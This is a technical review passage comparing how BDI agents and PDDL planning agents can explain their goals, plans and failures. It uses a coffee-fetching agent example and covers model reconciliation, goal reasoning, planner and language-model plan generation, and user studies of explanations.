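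*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) defines such corrections in a logic that separates what is true from what the agent knows. It starts from counterfactual explanations. For a plan that leads to some outcome, a counterfactual explanation is the closest plan that leads to the opposite outcome. Belle measures closeness by the plans' lengths, by how many kinds of facts their actions involve, or by both.

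The account then covers cases where the person helps the agent to reach a goal. The person's knowledge stands in for the truth, and the explanation supplies what the agent lacks:

| What is wrong | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing action | The closest plan that achieves the goal and lets the agent know it has done so | A robot drops an object without knowing that it is glass. The object breaks, but the robot does not know this. It should have checked the material first. |
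| Missing knowledge | The smallest true fact that the agent needs | The coffee agent does not know whether Ann is in. She is. |
| False belief | A true fact to add and a false belief to remove | The coffee agent believes that Ann is out, but she has come back. |

In the two coffee examples, the plan to get coffee from Ann's office would work, but the agent does not know that it can carry out the plan. Belle's definitions explicitly distinguish what is true from what the agent knows, whereas a reconciliation problem does not represent the truth separately.

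The definitions are also narrower because Belle assumes that the agent already understands correctly how actions work. These corrections can therefore add a fact about Ann but not a missing precondition of the kitchen machine. Belle leaves costs and optimality to future work, so the definitions could not explain why a plan of cost 4 is better than it looks.

### Dennis and Oren's dialogue for BDI agents

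A person may disagree with a BDI agent about what happened as well as about how the task works. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue that finds the source of such a disagreement. Each participant has their own version of the agent's plan library and their own execution trace, and they reveal these to each other step by step.

The dialogue uses a small language called SimpleBDI. Each plan has a set of conditions on the agent's beliefs, a list of changes to those beliefs and at most one action. The agent always selects the highest-ranked plan whose conditions hold. SimpleBDI has no separate goals, so programmers represent goals as beliefs.

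The participants can make the following moves:

| Move | When a participant can make it |
|---|---|
| Ask why the agent did, or did not do, an action at a certain time | At the start |
| Ask why the other participant thinks the action happened | After a question about why the agent did not do it |
| State that the action did, or did not, happen | After a question that assumes the opposite |
| State which plan the agent selected | After a question about an action or belief, or a claim that it selected a different plan |
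| State that a plan is not in their library, or that another plan ranks above it | After a claim about a plan (for ranking, once both participants have named one) |
| Ask why the agent selected a plan | After a claim about a plan |
| State how long a belief held | After a question about a plan |
| State that the belief did not hold | After a claim that it did |
| Ask why a belief did, or did not, hold | After a claim about the belief |
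| Report what the agent perceived | After a question about a belief |
| Accept a claim | After a claim about a plan or belief |

Each participant records what the other has claimed and denied, and discovers a disagreement when this record conflicts with their own trace or library.

Dennis and Oren's example is a rover that has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the person asks why it did not drive on at time 17. The robot asks why they think it should have. The person names the plan they expected, which has three conditions, and the two compare when each condition held:

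| Condition | Person's trace | Robot's trace |
|---|---|---|
| The rover is at the waypoint | True from time 14 | Agrees |
| It has the goal of reaching the second location | True from time 11 | Agrees |
| The terrain is safe | True from time 6 | False from time 15 |

When the person asks about the terrain, the robot reports that it perceived at time 15 that the terrain was no longer safe. This ends the dialogue, because a perception comes from outside the program and the participants cannot trace it back any further.

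In the second example, a robot inspects barrels at a storage site although the person expected it to inspect a wall. The two agree that both inspections were due, but find that the person's plan library ranks the wall first while the robot's ranks the barrels first.

Dennis and Oren prove several properties of these dialogues:

- If a participant's record of the other is accurate, each further move keeps it accurate.
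- Every dialogue ends. Questions about plans and beliefs lead to earlier and earlier times, and nobody can ask about a time before the start of the run.
- If the two traces contain different actions at the same time, some dialogue leads to the root cause, which is a missing plan, a different ranking or a different perception.
- If the two traces are identical, no dialogue finds a disagreement.

The third result guarantees only that a successful dialogue exists. A participant who accepts a claim they disagree with could miss the cause, so Dennis and Oren recommend always asking "why?" in such cases. A dialogue may also reveal only one of several disagreements. The participants would then have to update their beliefs and start again, but the method does not specify how.

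Both participants must also apply the rules of SimpleBDI correctly, without forgetting a belief or overlooking a plan. This is as demanding as Chakraborti and colleagues' assumption that the person is as good at planning as the agent. In Dennis and Oren's implementation, software also takes the person's role.

### Correcting a model and correcting a history

The two approaches look for different kinds of error:

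| | Model reconciliation | Dennis and Oren's dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What can differ | The initial state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions | Perceptions, beliefs over time, the plan library and its ranking |
| What the agent needs to know about the person beforehand | Their whole model, in the original version | Nothing |
| When the process ends | When the plan is optimal in the person's model | When no move is left to answer, ideally at the root of a disagreement |
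| What the result is | Corrections to the person's model | The point where the two accounts diverge |

Suppose the coffee agent's owner thinks Ann was in her office. A planning agent can correct this fact in the owner's version of the initial state, but the planning model does not include how or when the agent learned that Ann was out. If a BDI agent ranks office coffee first but goes to the kitchen, the dialogue can lead back to when it perceived that Ann had left. The owner may then realise that they saw her before that.

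The planning agent gives the better answer about the staff card. If the owner asks a BDI agent why it fetched its card, the agent names the plan containing this action. The owner, who thinks the machine works without a card, replies that this plan is not in their library, and the dialogue ends. The owner now knows which plan they were missing, but not that the machine needs a card. A programmer could record that precondition separately, as AgentSpeaX requires, but Dennis and Oren's dialogue has no move for mentioning it.

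## Can either agent explain where its goals and its plans came from?

Both agents start from things that somebody else wrote, and neither can explain those. To some extent, though, BDI agents can explain their goals and planners can explain their plans. The BDI coffee agent can trace its goal of getting a staff card back to the goal of getting kitchen coffee. The planning agent can show which later action needs the card, and the cost of a plan without its own card.

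### Where a planner's goal comes from

The planning agent's only goal is the line `(:goal (haveCoffee))` in its problem file. The planner reads this line before it searches for a plan, and the search never changes it. If someone asks why the agent has this goal, the agent can only restate the goal.

Research on explaining plans mostly accepts this limit. Chakraborti and colleagues' survey of the field covers only explanations of a plan as the solution to a given problem, and the goal is part of that problem. They expressly leave out goal reasoning.

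The planning agent is better at explaining its intermediate aims. It can answer "Why do you need a card?", which sounds like a question about a goal, by citing the causal link from the card to the kitchen machine. The only aim it can't explain is `haveCoffee`, at the end of the chain.

Another part of the system may have information about a goal's origin that the planner lacks. *Explainable Composition of Aggregated Assistants* describes a 2020 design in which a planner combines several software assistants into one. A separate component turns each user request into a formal goal, and an alert that a service has gone down can also trigger a goal. The system keeps its goals on a stack and notifies the user whenever it returns to an earlier one. If the system stored each request or alert with the resulting goal, it could explain where the goal came from.

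### Where a BDI agent's goal comes from

A BDI agent receives a goal as an event, and its trace can link that event to a higher goal, a new belief or a message. For example, the beer robot in Davies and Esfandiari's trace adopted its goal because its owner had asked for a beer. Suppose the coffee agent has this additional plan:

`+tired(owner) : true <- !getCoffee.`

When the agent comes to believe that its owner is tired, it selects this plan and adopts the goal of getting coffee. It can later give the owner's tiredness as its reason. The logs that Yan and colleagues use also record when an agent suspends or removes a goal, so a program could check whether the agent still had the goal at a given time.

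Some explanation methods cannot trace a plan this far back. AgentSpeaX, for example, does not yet cover plans that a belief triggers, such as this one. Winikoff and colleagues note that they would need explicit links between changes of belief and earlier actions to explain such plans faithfully. For instance, if the agent had learned by asking that its owner was tired, the trace would have to connect the answer to the question.

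Suppose the programmer wrote `!getCoffee.` into the program as an initial goal. The agent adopts the goal when it starts up, and nothing earlier in the trace could explain it. In that case the BDI agent, like the planner, cannot explain where its goal came from. With the plan about tiredness, the agent can explain the goal by the owner's tiredness, but it cannot explain why a tired owner should get coffee, because the programmer decided that.

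Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a "ladder of intentions" with the agent's actions at the bottom and the designer's intentions at the top. Each level contains the causes of the level below. A BDI trace can supply reasons on the lower levels, but not at the top, because the designer's intentions lie outside the agent.

A goal also differs from an agent's reason for having it. Zuppiroli and colleagues treat a goal as a description that several agents can share, even if their motives differ. The owner and the coffee agent can both have the goal that the owner gets coffee, the owner because of a bad night and the agent because of a request, so an explanation of where the goal came from would be different for each. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023) give a logical account of causes that includes goals that change because of a request.

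### Recording why a goal advanced or stalled

An AgentSpeak agent normally pursues any goal it receives, provided that it has an applicable plan. It does not first consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues, in *Goal Reasoning and Explanations Generation in BDI-extended Agents*, object that BDI agents therefore cannot justify how a desire became an intention. They build on belief-based goal processing, a model by Castelfranchi and Paglieri in which a goal has to pass through four stages. For the coffee agent, these could work as follows:

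| Stage | What the agent checks | Coffee example | Status if the goal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a reason to want this? | The owner is tired. | Active |
| Evaluation | Does anything rule it out? | The owner does not have coffee already. | Pursuable |
| Deliberation | Does a more important goal conflict with it? | The mail can wait. | Chosen |
| Checking | Is there a plan whose conditions hold? | A staff card is available. | Executive |

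An active goal corresponds to a desire in the BDI model, and an executive goal to an intention. At each stage, the agent builds arguments from its beliefs, works out which of them survive the objections, and saves them as the reason for the goal's new status. A complete explanation includes the arguments on both sides, while a partial one includes only those the agent accepted.

For example, a rescue robot has to decide whether to take an injured man to hospital. He has a broken bone, which suggests a severe injury, but the break is in his arm, which suggests a less severe one. The robot detects that the fracture is open, which its rules always treat as severe, so it activates the goal of taking him to hospital. The partial explanation leaves out the objection about the arm, so a supervisor who wants to know whether the robot considered it needs the complete explanation.

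A goal can also lose its status if it becomes impossible, the reason for it disappears, or the agent prefers a conflicting goal. Since the agent stores the reasons why goals did not advance, it can explain why it is *not* getting coffee, for instance because the mail was more urgent.

Three members of the same group have extended this to contrastive questions, which ask why a goal has one status rather than another. The agent logs every change in its beliefs and in the status of its goals, so that it can reconstruct what it believed at the time in question. It then looks for one of three things:

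- a missing belief that would have let the goal advance;
- a belief that blocked the goal;
- a preference for a conflicting goal.

In the paper's example, someone asks a cleaning robot why its goal of mopping a wet spot is active rather than executive. The goal never became pursuable, so the method first narrows the question to why it didn't. It then looks for beliefs that blocked the goal. The robot believed at the time that its mop was broken and that no replacement was available. The method identifies a set of such conditions but leaves the final choice of explanation for later work.

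The additional stages let the agent explain more, but they require the programmer to write more rules. The rescue robot can cite the rule that open fractures are severe, but it has no record of why its programmer included that rule.

### Agents that form or reject goals around a planner

A planning agent can have a history of goals too, if another component selects them. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, uses this term for the study of agents that can deliberate about and select their own objectives. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes the cycle in one such system, ActorSim. The agent formulates possible goals, selects some and generates plans for them. If a plan fails, the agent can try another plan, defer the goal until conditions change, or drop the goal.

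Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, consider what such an agent should be able to explain. Their main example is a delivery drone that comes across a serious car accident. It abandons or suspends its delivery, forms a new goal of helping the victims and flies the driver to hospital. The extra weight uses so much fuel that the drone can no longer deliver the package, so it goes home. Its operator may then want to know:

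- whether it was pursuing another goal;
- why it helped the driver instead of completing the delivery;
- why it did not complete the delivery afterwards.

An ordinary planner could help answer the last question by showing that no plan fits the remaining fuel. Answering the other two requires a record of how the drone formed its goal. To explain a new goal, the agent may have to trace it back through its interpretation of an unexpected event and its detection of that event to the plan it was following at the time.

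Dannenhauer and colleagues call explainable goal reasoning an open problem, and they wrote the drone's answers by hand to illustrate it. The drone justifies helping the driver by saying that it is programmed to prevent the loss of human life, so this explanation also ends with the programmer. Dannenhauer and colleagues also worry about storage, because an agent might carry out thousands of actions and change its goals several times before anyone asks a question. It could save many alternative plans as evidence for its decisions, or save less and compute explanations only when asked.

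An agent may also keep the user's goal but refuse to pursue it in the expected way. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built such agents in *R-HTN*, using hierarchical task network planning, which breaks tasks down with ready-made methods, much as a BDI agent does. The designer adds directives, such as a rule to stay out of danger zones. Before each action, the agent checks whether its current state violates a directive and, if not, whether the action would lead to a violation. If either is true, one version stops and waits for a new command, while the other changes its tasks. For example, if moving down would take a drone into a danger zone, the drone compares the three other directions and takes the one that leaves it closest to its destination.

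This design makes part of the explanation easy to obtain. The program has to identify the violated directive to respond to it, so if it also logged the directive, the drone could explain why it took a detour. That would be much simpler than reconstructing the drone's reasons from its route.

### Several intentions at once

Agents often pursue more than one goal at a time. Montese gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes when another vehicle cuts in. A good explanation would include both of the car's intentions, to change lanes and to stay safe, and the fact that it put safety first once the two conflicted. According to Montese, existing methods that explain behaviour by its purpose assume a single goal or pick out the most probable ones, and none explains how an agent handles several intentions together.

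A BDI agent at least stores its intentions separately, so it can list them. But the rules of AgentSpeaX compare only plans for the same goal. If the coffee agent delivered the mail before going to the kitchen, these rules would produce reasons for each activity but not for their order.

Montese's own work starts from observed behaviour instead of stored intentions. A program records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and where the action leads. The probability that an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and ends up in state *s′* is:

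`P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)`

The researcher specifies a possible desire, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire is the total probability of all the paths from its current state that lead to fulfilling it.

This number depends on both how much the agent tries and how easy the task is. Suppose a robot heads for the kitchen only 20% of the time but gets coffee on 90% of those trips. Its intention to get coffee is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A robot that always tries but succeeds only 18% of the time gets the same score. Montese therefore adds a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action with this desire in mind. The potential intention is 0.9 for the first robot and 0.18 for the second, so only the second is doing all it can.

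The work on priorities between intentions is still in progress, but it could be applied to agents whose internal reasoning nobody can read. However, the desires are the researcher's hypotheses, so a good fit with the behaviour does not prove that the agent has those goals. A BDI trace is better evidence of an agent's goals because it records goals the program used.

### Where the plan comes from

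A planner can use its planning model to show why each step is needed and what an alternative would cost, but it cannot explain the model itself. If someone asks why the kitchen machine needs a card, the planner can only cite the precondition.

A BDI agent uses plans that its programmer wrote in advance. It can explain which goal a plan was for and why the plan was applicable, but often not why the plan works. If asked why it fetched a card, the coffee agent can answer that this is part of its plan for kitchen coffee. The programmer knew that the machine needs a card, but the AgentSpeak program doesn't record this.

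A Jason programmer can supply some of this information within the plan. AgentSpeaX treats a test of a belief, such as `?haveCard`, as a step with that belief as its precondition, and the addition of a belief, such as `+haveCard`, as a step with that belief as its effect. If the agent added this belief after fetching its card and tested it before using the machine, a program could infer the same causal link that a planner uses.

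Even a list of preconditions and effects may not explain every step. In the published coffee tree, no later action depends on paying at the shop, so a program that computed causal links would find no purpose for the payment. The BDI agent pays because its programmer wrote that step into the plan. A planner can usually explain its steps because it adds a step only if the model contains a reason for it.

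Some recent BDI systems use language models to generate plans. Winikoff and colleagues warn that this may make behaviour harder to trace because the generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure. To explain where such a plan came from, the agent would at least need to record that a language model wrote it and what the model was asked.

### Plans look forward and traces look back

An agent can use its plan to explain what it intends to do and its trace to explain what it has done. Before leaving the desk, the planning agent can list all three actions of its kitchen plan. A BDI agent that has just committed to kitchen coffee can name its plan, but it has not yet decided whose card to use.

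The BDI agent can explain its behavior better after a plan fails. Suppose the kitchen machine is broken. The BDI agent's plan fails, it goes to the shop instead, and its trace records both the failure and the new choice. The planning agent updates its model, plans again from the kitchen, and also goes to the shop. But if it keeps only its current model and plan, it cannot explain why it went to the kitchen, because that trip was pointless according to the updated model.

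A planning agent can avoid this problem by keeping a history. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) argue in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* that agents that plan and act should be able to explain why they chose a plan, what they then did, and how they responded when events diverged from the plan. To do this, an agent needs a memory of the options it considered, the actions it carried out and the unexpected events that made it revise its plan. A planning agent with such a memory could explain its past much as a BDI agent does. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all their requirements.

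*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of a rover that detects an obstacle on its way to one waypoint and goes to a different one instead. The agent controlling the rover received the sensor data, formed the belief that there was an obstacle and changed the plan, so it can use this history to explain the diversion. It could also show the operator a picture of the obstacle. The picture would be particularly useful if the rover had mistaken a shadow for a rock, because the agent's trace would contain the false belief but nothing to show that it was false.

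People who see only an agent's movements may be unable to tell whether it has changed its goal or its plan. In another of Dannenhauer and colleagues' scenarios, the delivery drone normally avoids flying over water. A fire forces it to take a different route to its destination, and it then flies home over the water because it is low on fuel. The operator, who does not know about the fire, might reasonably think the drone had picked up a second package, even though its goal never changed.

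The following table compares a BDI agent that keeps a trace with a PDDL planning agent that keeps its model and current plan:

| Question | What a BDI agent can answer | Information it uses | What a PDDL planning agent can answer | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this goal? | Which event, belief or higher goal led to it, unless it was an initial goal | Trace and plan library | That the goal is part of the problem | Goal in the planning model |
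| Why this step? | Which plan and goal it belongs to, and why the plan was applicable | Trace and plan library | Which later action or goal needs its effect | Plan, preconditions and effects |
| Why not that? | Which condition failed, or which option the agent preferred, if the alternative is in its library | Plan library, past beliefs and preferences | What the best plan with the alternative would cost, or that the planner found none | Planning model, by planning again |
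| Is it the best? | Only that the agent preferred it to the other applicable plans | Preferences | Whether any valid plan in the model costs less, if the planner is optimal | Action costs and the rest of the model |
| What changed? | Which belief changed or which plan failed, and what the agent did next | Trace | Which fact that the plan relies on no longer holds, if the agent monitors its plan; past changes only with a separate history | Causal links and current state |

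## What can be explained when a BDI agent uses a planner?

A BDI agent gives up on a goal when none of its plans for that goal applies or works, even if it could still reach the goal by combining its actions in a new way. Some BDI agents can therefore call a planner to find such a combination. They usually do this as a last resort, because planning from scratch takes much longer than selecting a ready-made plan.

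A BDI agent that uses a planner has both an execution trace and a planning model, so it can use both in its explanations. But it can connect the two only if it records enough information when it calls the planner.

### Ways of calling a planner

The simplest method is to give the agent a planning action that the programmer can use inside a plan. AgentSpeak(PL), an extension of AgentSpeak by Meneguzzi and Luck, has an action called `genplan`. The programmer puts it in a fallback plan at the end of the library, so the agent reaches it only after its other plans for the goal have failed. The action works as follows:

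1. It turns the agent's beliefs into an initial state and the agent's goal into a goal state.
2. It turns each plan in the library into a planning action. The plan's context condition becomes the precondition, and the programmer supplies the effects.
3. It calls a standard planner.
4. It turns the result into the body of a new AgentSpeak plan, which the agent adopts as an intention.

Because of the second step, a generated plan can keep the programmer's names for intermediate goals. For example, it could include "get shop coffee" as one step, where a planner using only basic actions would list the walk, the payment and the coffee separately. However, the programmer has to write the conditions carefully. In the coffee library, `haveMoney` is a condition for choosing the shop, one level above `getShopCoffee`. Unless the programmer repeated it in the plan for `getShopCoffee`, the planner could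 send the agent to the shop without money.

Xu, Bauters and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems*, object that such systems make the programmer decide when the agent may plan, although nobody can predict all the occasions when it will need to. They build planning into the rules of CAN, a BDI language with a formal definition. The planner receives goal(*s*, *f*), which is Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) without the plans *P*: reach *s*, but give up if *f* becomes true. An agent can adopt such a goal in three situations:

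- The programmer specified the goal but wrote no plan for it.
- A rule adds the goal when the agent comes to hold certain beliefs.
- The agent had a plan, but it is blocked and the usual recovery from failure has not helped.

Each situation gives a different answer to "why did you make your own plan?", so the trace should record which one occurred.

CAN agents plan either offline or online. In offline planning, the planner returns a complete sequence of actions before the agent acts. In online planning, it returns one action, the agent performs it, and the planner starts again from the agent's new beliefs. Xu and colleagues prove that an offline call succeeds exactly when the planner finds a sequence that the agent can carry out to reach *s*, provided that nothing else interferes. They illustrate the design with a household robot but leave a full implementation for later.

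### Looking ahead through the plan library

A planner can also help an agent choose between plans it already has. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts from a task to carry out, not a state to reach. The planner uses a library of methods to break compound tasks into smaller ones until only actions remain, and backtracks if it gets stuck.

This closely resembles a BDI plan library. De Silva (2017), in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, lists the main correspondences:

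| BDI agent | HTN planner |
|---|---|
| Goal that triggers plans, such as `!getCoffee` | Compound task |
| Action | Primitive task |
| Plan | Method |
| Context condition | Condition on the state |
| Steps in sequence | Ordering constraints |

The main difference is that an HTN planner breaks down the whole task before execution, whereas a BDI agent makes each choice during execution. CANPlan, an extension of CAN, lets the programmer mark parts of a plan that the agent may start only after finding a complete breakdown that works. This is useful when a mistake would be irreversible or use up an important resource.

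Suppose the coffee agent has a staff card and money, but believes the kitchen machine is broken. The context condition for kitchen coffee requires only the card, so an ordinary BDI agent might still set off for the kitchen. An agent with lookahead would find that the last step could not work, so it would go to the shop instead.

The trace has to record this reasoning. Otherwise, because the condition for kitchen coffee held but the agent went to the shop, Winikoff's tree-based rules would attribute the choice to a preference for shop coffee. The agent actually rejected kitchen coffee because that plan would have failed.

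An HTN planner can keep its breakdown of tasks along with the plan. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026), a solution consists of the actions, their ordering and a decomposition tree that records how the planner refined each task. With this tree, an agent could explain that it fetched its card as part of getting kitchen coffee.

De Silva also shows that a BDI agent with lookahead finds exactly the same solutions as an HTN planner when the HTN methods are translated into BDI plans. However, the translation lists all the steps of a method as parallel and turns the ordering constraints into failure conditions, so a program that looked for the order of the steps in the plan body would find none.

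If the agent can't look ahead, the translation also loses some of what the HTN library could express:

- *Some orderings.* Suppose task A must come before C and D, and B must come before D. BDI plans combine steps only in sequence or in parallel. Doing A and B before C and D makes C wait for B unnecessarily, while running "A then C" alongside "B then D" allows D to come before A.
- *Forced interleaving.* An HTN can require a step of one task to occur between two steps of another. CAN has no way to express this.
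- *Conditions immediately before a step.* A CAN plan can only test the condition at some earlier point and then make sure that no other step undoes it.
- *Some solutions.* To avoid plans that might fail later, the programmer has to make their context conditions more cautious.

De Silva illustrates a cautious condition with an agent that gets dressed and then travels to work. The agent can walk a short distance in casual clothes, but needs coins for the bus if it dresses formally. On a Friday it may dress either way. If it has no coins, the cautious condition rules out the whole plan, because the agent might choose formal clothes. If asked why it stayed at home, the agent could cite the missing coins, even though it could have dressed casually and walked.

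### When every coffee plan fails

Suppose the coffee agent has its own card but no money, and Ann and the other colleagues are out. It fetches its card and walks to the kitchen, where it finds the machine broken. The office plan does not apply because Ann is out, and the shop plan does not apply because the agent has no money. The agent therefore calls a planner with the goal `haveCoffee`.

The agent also runs errands, so it has an action, `withdrawCash`, that no coffee plan uses. This action requires the agent to have a bank card and be at the cash machine. Its effect is `haveMoney`, and its action cost is 1.

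With the planning model from the first section, the planner would return a single action, `getCoffee(kitchen)`. The agent is in the kitchen and has a card, so the model treats the action that has just failed as possible. The modeller has to add a precondition that the machine works, and the agent has to update its beliefs after the failure. The planner then returns this plan, at a cost of 11:

```
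goto(cashMachine), withdrawCash, goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop)
```

The agent's owner might ask several questions about it:

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Why were you getting coffee? | You asked me to. | Trace |
| Why didn't you get it from the kitchen? | I tried, but the machine was broken. | Trace |
| Why did you make a new plan? | Ann was out and I had no money, so none of my other plans applied. | Trace and plan library |
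| Why did you go to the cash machine? | I needed money to pay at the shop. | Generated plan and planning model |
| Why didn't you go straight to the shop? | I found no plan that worked without withdrawing money first. | Planning model, by planning again |

Using the trace alone, the agent could explain its trip to the cash machine only by citing its goal and the fact that the trip was part of a generated plan. With only the planning model, it could explain what the money was for, but could not report that it had already tried the kitchen. If the owner asked why the agent did not wait for Ann, neither would help, because waiting is not in the plan library or the planning model.

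To join the two sources, the agent should log the following at each call:

- the goal and any failure condition it gave the planner;
- the beliefs that served as the initial state;
- the version of the action descriptions;
- the planner it used, and whether that planner guarantees an optimal plan;
- the plan that came back, or the fact that none did;
- the number of the intention that made the call and will carry out the plan.

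The saved beliefs matter because the agent already has money when it reaches the shop, so a program that planned again from its current beliefs would find no reason for the trip to the cash machine.

An online planner would return `goto(cashMachine)` without the later steps, so no causal link would show what the trip was for. To explain the trip, the planner would also have to save the rest of the solution, if it computed one.

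Using a planner also helps an agent explain its handwritten plans. Once someone has supplied the preconditions and effects that the planner needs, the agent can use them to explain why its handwritten kitchen plan includes fetching a card.

A later version of AgentSpeak(PL) can add a generated plan to the library for reuse. It works backwards through the plan's actions to find what must be true at the start, and makes this the context condition. For the new coffee plan, the main condition would be having a bank card. This condition shows when the plan can work, but to explain why the agent created it, the stored plan would need a link to the log of the original planner call.

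### Language models and learned components

A language model can replace the planner. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2025), an agent with no applicable plan sends the model its goals, beliefs and available actions, with descriptions in English. The model writes new AgentSpeak plans, which may introduce new goals and beliefs but not new actions.

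In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach its home but has no plans for getting there. With the new plans, the agent stops if it is at home, moves towards home if it perceives it nearby, and otherwise moves in a random free direction and tries again. The last plan uses an invented goal, choosing a free direction, so the agent calls the model again for a plan to achieve it.

Winikoff and colleagues' concern about unstable symbolic structure applies only partly to these plans. They have triggers, context conditions and bodies, so a trace can still show that the agent moved at random because it did not perceive its home. Explaining why a plan should work is harder because the language model relies on names and descriptions instead of preconditions and effects, so there may be no causal links to compute. The names it invents can also change between runs.

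Ciatto and colleagues tested four language models from around early 2025, all now long out of date, with five runs each. The agent reached home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. About once per run, GPT-4.1 used an existing goal in a way that did not fit the goal's description. With any model that does this, an explanation based on the description could be wrong even if the agent succeeds.

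*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* presents a symbolic alternative, a tool that generates AgentSpeak plans from a logical formula for the goal. An explanation could then cite the formula that the plan's actions satisfy.

Learned components can also affect which plan an agent selects. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and context conditions are English sentences. A language-inference model determines whether a condition follows from the agent's beliefs. If the coffee agent believed that Ann had gone to lunch, the model would have to determine whether it followed that she was in her office, and the trace could record the result but not how the model produced it.

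The May 2026 *Programme* of EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, includes two designs that combine learning with BDI agents in opposite ways. In a driving system by Wang, Amado and Cardoso, a neural network estimates the risk of a collision, and a BDI agent takes that estimate as a belief and decides what to do. The agent could explain that it braked because it believed the risk was high, but explaining the estimate would require a separate method for the network. Islam and colleagues instead have a learned controller schedule the pumps in a water network while a BDI agent supervises safety. The BDI agent's trace could explain why the agent intervened, but not why the controller chose its ordinary schedule.

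Agiollo and Omicini warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to drop explicit beliefs, goals and intentions because a learned model seems to make them unnecessary. The BDI rules for explanation cannot be applied without them, though a log of the agent's behaviour can still help explain what it did. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns such a log into a structured report and then a short narrative. The reports were substantially more faithful to the trace than those a language model produced when prompted directly. But a report that is faithful to the trace may still miss the causes of the behaviour, since the trace may not include what led a learned model to its output.

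### Explaining a system with several components

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) proposes a way to combine explanations from different components. In the paper's example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The car has one component for sensing and control, one with rules for common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. An investigator asks why the car didn't stop. The system answers that there was a car close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second part and finds that the image software had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages were in the way.

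In Winikoff's design, each component has its own "black box", which records relevant details, and its own explainer, which uses a method suited to that component. The user uses a single interface, which passes questions to the explainers and omits from their answers what the user already knows. When one component relied on another, its explainer's answer refers to that other component, so the interface can send follow-up questions to the right explainer.

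If the owner asked the coffee agent "why did you go to the cash machine?", the BDI explainer would give the goal and the failed plans, and refer to the planner for the choice of steps. The planner's explainer would add that the agent needed money. If the owner then asked why the agent thought the kitchen machine was broken, the explainer for the agent's sensors would handle the question.

The interface can find the right explainer if the system tags each action with the component that chose it. This gets difficult when several components contribute to an action. For example, the planner chose the trip to the cash machine, but the BDI agent decided to call the planner and carried out the plan. Questions about actions that did not happen are harder still, because there is no action to tag. The system would have to work out which component might have chosen the alternative.

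Winikoff leaves these problems open, along with how much each black box should store and how to protect it from tampering. An explainer could use only the black box, which keeps the explainer separate from the running system but may require a lot of storage. It could also test the component directly, for instance by showing the image software a slightly different picture of the pedestrian. Yan and colleagues, who presented at EMAS in 2026, have since extended their multi-level framework from single agents to multi-agent systems, with separate concepts for the agents' organisation, environment and interactions.

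## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

People can like an explanation without getting much use from it. Someone waiting for coffee may be pleased to hear that the agent preferred its own card, and may trust the agent more as a result, but still not notice when it makes a mistake. Experiments on explanations measure four different things:

- *Preference:* which explanation people like best or find most satisfying.
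- *Trust:* how far they say they would rely on the system.
- *Understanding:* how well they know why the system acted as it did. Most studies only ask people how well they think they understand.
- *Warranted trust:* whether they trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

### What people want to hear from a BDI agent

In a survey by Winikoff and Sidorenko, a phone assistant called SAM buys its owner a bus ticket home. This is a surprise, because the owner usually walks or cycles. Participants rated and ranked five explanations, which combined some or all of these elements:

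- *Beliefs:* no bicycle was available, but money was.
- *A valuing:* the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to the owner.
- *A desire:* SAM wanted the owner to be able to catch the bus.
- *A link:* the owner needed a ticket to take the bus.

Participants ranked explanations that combined beliefs with a valuing first. Explanations with only a valuing and those with all four elements (beliefs, a desire, a valuing and a link) came next, and their rankings did not differ significantly. Explanations with only beliefs, or with beliefs and a desire, came last. In a statistical model of the rankings, including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including a desire by 1.7, while including a link reduced them by 69%. But only the longest explanation contained a link, so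 people may have disliked its length rather than the link itself.

Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single element are too short, because people preferred the valuing with beliefs to the valuing alone. The strong result for valuings may be partly due to the story. SAM's owner could have walked, so beliefs about bicycles and money cannot explain why SAM chose the bus. A story with only one available option might have given a different result.

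The study in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* asked 33 people from academic institutions about a kitchen robot. In one of its six scenarios, the user asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher before it has collected any cups. Participants rated how surprised they were, whether they wanted an explanation, and how useful they found six kinds:

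| Content of the explanation | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key conditions behind the action, such as the dishwasher being closed | 4.38 |
| The key conditions and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| Only a specific action | 1.53 |

The goal probably scored so low because the user had given the order and already knew it. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. This estimate is less certain than 120 answers would suggest, because they came from only 33 people.

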